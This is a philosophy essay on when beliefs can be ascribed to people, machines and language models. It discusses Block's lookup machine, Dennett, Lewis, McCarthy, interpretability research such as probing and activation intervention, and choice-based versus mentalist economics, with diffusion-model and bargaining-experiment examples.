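Block's machine is a problem for Dennett, who equates being a believer with being predictable from the intentional stance. Dennett requires the strategy to work "reliably and voluminously", which rules out a machine with only a few canned answers, but Block designed his to meet that requirement for any conversation of up to an hour. The requirement does help explain why nobody will meet such a machine. On Block's figures, each further remark by the judge multiplies the number of entries by 10¹⁵, so anything that keeps up a long conversation must work out its replies some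 other way.

Dennett also refuses to draw conclusions from things that couldn't physically exist. If physicists found something that attracted iron but lacked the internal alignment of ordinary magnets, their theory of magnetism would be wrong, and that would matter more to them than whether to call the thing a magnet. Dennett takes the same view of a believer with nothing suitable inside. He accepts that a head full of sawdust couldn't sustain beliefs, and says that a plausible exception would refute his whole theory.

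This is a good reason to trust predictive success in practice, but it doesn't fully answer Block. If rich behaviour and the right inner structure always go together, then the behaviour is a reliable sign of belief. It doesn't follow that believing consists in being predictable. Block had also considered critics who would require an intelligent system to avoid a list that grows out of control. He replied that this requirement concerns how the system produces its behaviour, so anyone who adds it has already accepted his main point.

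He also doubted that the machine was as infeasible as it looks. A vocabulary of 850 words is reportedly enough for normal conversation. People get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a machine that only had to converse as well as most of them could use fewer stored replies and a few tricks for changing the subject.

### Whose inner causes?

Lewis thinks an inner state needn't play its usual causal role in every individual, as with the paralysed arm. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) gives the example of a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. When its hardware is in a certain state, the number 6099241494 is in register 17. This is true because of the effect that the state has in calculators of that model. Suppose a factory fault gives the state different effects in one calculator. Lewis thinks we should still say that the number is in register 17, because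 the faulty calculator is still a 58C.

Similarly, the interpreter looks for the scheme that makes the best sense of Karl's whole kind, including how its members might have behaved in other circumstances. The interpreter then applies that scheme to Karl, even if a different scheme would better fit Karl alone. Someone who only wants to predict what the faulty calculator will do next should study that calculator and ignore the others.

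Lewis can easily say why a lone super-spartan among ordinary humans is in pain: she is in the state that makes the rest of us wince. A whole species of super-spartans is harder for him, because he holds that exceptions can't be too common. But Putnam's super-spartans dislike their pain and hide it only with great effort, so it still has most of its usual causal role and lacks only the last step, from wanting to scream to screaming.

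Peacocke's body raises the question of which kind it belongs to. A scheme for humans would presumably assign attitudes based on brain states, and the body has no brain. Under a scheme for computer-operated bodies, it might have beliefs after all. Lewis admits that it can be unclear which kind to use, and says that if different choices lead to conflicting ascriptions, what the individual believes is to that extent indeterminate.

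It is less obvious what Lewis should say about Block's machine. Elliott reports that Lewis often preferred to treat a person's entire system of beliefs and desires as a single state, because we can learn little from folk psychology about how it divides into parts. The machine's place in its store of conversations is also a single state, which changes with everything the judge types and causes a suitable reply. If a theory of belief requires only this, the machine seems to qualify as a believer, and excluding it requires some claim about finer structure.

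Lewis also acknowledges that whether Karl is in pain seems to be a fact about Karl, and that it is odd for this to depend, as it does on his view, even partly on what happens inside other people. He calls his view a compromise between this thought and the thought that there can be exceptional individuals.

### Thermostats, programs and language models

John McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) calls ascribing a belief to a machine *legitimate* when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour or repair it. McCarthy ascribes mental qualities one at a time, so he can say that a machine believes something without first showing that it has consciousness or a sense of humour. He starts with things much simpler than people, such as a thermostat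 with only three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or all right.

An engineer with a complete listing of a program could in principle predict its behaviour without mentioning beliefs. McCarthy gives several reasons to mention them anyway. The listing doesn't show the program's current state. A simulation might run a billion times too slowly, and no finite number of simulations would establish a general claim about the program's behaviour. An engineer can also diagnose a fault as a false belief, then look for where the program stores it.

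In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), McCarthy complains that Dennett requires too complete a set of beliefs and goals before he will call something a believer. McCarthy compares this to starting the number system at 2 to convince sceptics that numbers are worth having. The thermostat is like the number 1, which is uninteresting by itself but would be odd to leave out. He also suspects that we could ascribe beliefs to some systems without ascribing goals to them.

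He also warns that words like "belief" have a meaning only within rough theories, and that using them outside those theories can leave us with questions that have no answer. Suppose one ski instructor says that a student wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees, and another blames the way he placed his weight. They may settle the matter by watching a film of the fall, because they share a theory of skiing. Neither has to describe a whole world in which the student bent his knees. On this view, the question of what Block's machine believes may have no answer, because our rough theory of belief may not cover such a machine, just as the instructors' theory may not cover skiing on the Moon.

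McCarthy's point about repairs suggests a firmer answer. Suppose Aunt Bertha thinks the shop shuts at five, but it now shuts at six. If someone tells her, she will change what she says about the shop, when she sets out and what she advises her neighbour. Nothing in Block's machine stores the closing time. To correct the "belief", the programmers would have to rewrite every conversation where the time matters. Ascribing the belief to the machine predicts its replies but doesn't help anyone find the fault.

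We can ask the same question about language models, since an observer can ascribe beliefs to them from either their outputs or their internal activity. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that researchers should describe the insides of AI systems in terms of beliefs, desires and probabilities as well as mechanisms. One of his goals is *thought logging*, a running record of all of a system's relevant attitudes. In a common method called *probing*, researchers train a simple program to read information from a model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it.

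Changing the activity is a stronger test. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an experiment in which the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced activity that corresponded to Texas with activity that corresponded to California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Block's machine has no such intermediate step to change. The paper also reports that the model could misdescribe its own workings. The model added 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one. These examples show that some answers depend on an inner state standing for something the question doesn't mention. Whether such a state counts as a belief depends on how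 widely the model uses it.

### What everyday ascriptions claim

So far we have assumed that an ascription could be false because of what is going on inside the agent. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, doubts that people usually make any claim about such inner workings when they ascribe a belief. When his niece freely confesses to her mother that she has done something wrong, he explains this by saying that she believes her mother loves her unconditionally. On his account, which he takes from Gilbert Ryle, the explanation works by fitting the confession into a pattern in which she tells her mother about everything important, feels safe with her and expects to be forgiven. This helps him understand his niece better without guessing at the processes in her head.

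Curry separates two meanings of "cause". The confession *depends* on the belief if she wouldn't have confessed without it. The belief *produces* the confession if it is a working part of the mechanism that generated the confession. Curry thinks everyday explanations normally claim only dependence. Many psychologists assume that people also mean production, but he argues that they cite Davidson for this and have no experimental evidence of their own. He allows that plenty of people would say beliefs produce behaviour if asked for a theory, but how people interpret one another can differ from how they describe it.

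If Curry is right, no ordinary discovery about the niece's brain would show that her uncle had been wrong about her. But it doesn't follow that Block's machine believes whatever Aunt Bertha would, because the patterns Curry has in mind include thoughts and feelings as well as outward acts. A machine that types "I feel safe with you" produces only the part of the pattern that a judge can read. Curry's claim is also about what people mean when they say that someone believes something, and he leaves open whether scientists will find beliefs among the brain's mechanisms.

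### Are choices the only evidence?

Gul and Pesendorfer restrict economics to evidence about choices, which leads to a similar dispute. They argue that facts about the brain can't refute an economic model, because economists who use the model make no claim about the brain. They are right if a utility function only summarizes what someone chooses, and in that case it makes no difference whether there is a mind behind the choices. On the mentalist view that Dietrich and List defend, an economist who ignores evidence other than choices is like a doctor who still defines polio by its symptoms after the virus has been discovered.

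The dispute matters in practice when two models predict the same choices. The colleague may weigh the chance of rain, or she may take whatever is by the door. An observer could see whether she looks at the sky before taking the umbrella. He could ask her why she took it, though people sometimes give reasons they didn't act on. A brain scan might show whether her response to the forecast affects what she does next, if anyone knew what to look for. The observer could also intervene, for example by showing her a different forecast, so that the models predict different choices.

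Response times can sometimes separate models that no choice between the same two options could. An earlier problem was that an agent who cares twice as much makes the same choices as one who chooses twice as carefully. In the *diffusion model*, developed by the psychologist Roger Ratcliff, someone gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one of them by a set amount. Let v be the average rate at which the evidence comes to favour the better option, and a the amount she requires before she decides. With the noise set to 1, the probability P that she takes the better option and her average decision time are

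P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2va)) and time = (a/v) · (2P − 1).

The probability depends only on v multiplied by a, but the time depends on v divided into a. Here are two versions of the colleague, with invented numbers:

| | v | a | Takes the umbrella | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares more, decides hastily | 0.424 | 1 | 70% | 0.9 seconds |
| Cares less, decides carefully | 0.212 | 2 | 70% | 3.8 seconds |

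An observer with a stopwatch could easily tell these two apart, but he would be assuming that she decides in this way and that her thinking is equally noisy in both versions. He would learn how strong her preference is relative to that noise, not on an absolute scale.

*Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Eric Johnson, Colin Camerer and colleagues, 2002) reports a bargaining experiment that shows what an observer can learn from where people look. The first player offers the second a share of about $5. If the second player refuses, the sum falls to $2.50 and she makes the next offer. If the first player refuses that, the sum falls to $1.25 and he makes the last offer. If she refuses, both get nothing.

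Selfish players who think ahead would reason backward from the last round. In that round, the first player could keep almost all of the $1.25. The second player would therefore have to offer him about $1.25 in the middle round, which would leave her with $1.25. So he would need to offer her only $1.25 at the start. But players offered $2.11 on average. They may have wanted to be fair or may not have thought about the later rounds, and either explanation predicts a generous first offer.

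The amounts for the three rounds were hidden in boxes on a computer screen, and each box opened only while the player pointed at it with the mouse. Anyone who reasons backwards has to study the later amounts. Without special instruction, players didn't look at the boxes in the right order, or for long enough, to be reasoning in this way. The team also changed the opponent, then taught the players how to reason backwards:

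| Opponent | Average offer |
|---|---|
| Another person | $2.11 |
| A computer that the players knew would play selfishly and without mistakes | $1.84 |
| The same kind of computer, after the lesson | $1.22 |

People have no need to be fair to a computer, so the first fall, of 27 cents, roughly measures how much fairness mattered. The second fall, of 62 cents, is about 70 per cent of the total fall, which suggests that failing to think ahead mattered more. The team drew the same conclusion.

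Gul and Pesendorfer could point out that the offers in the table are themselves choices, and that much of the evidence came from putting players in new choice situations. But without the record of what players looked at, it would remain possible that the lesson had simply told them which offer the experimenters wanted. The record shows that they weren't reasoning backwards before the lesson and that their search changed after it. The record is better at ruling out explanations than at confirming them. A player who never opens the last box can't be working back from the amount inside it, but one who studies it for several seconds might be doing almost anything with the number.
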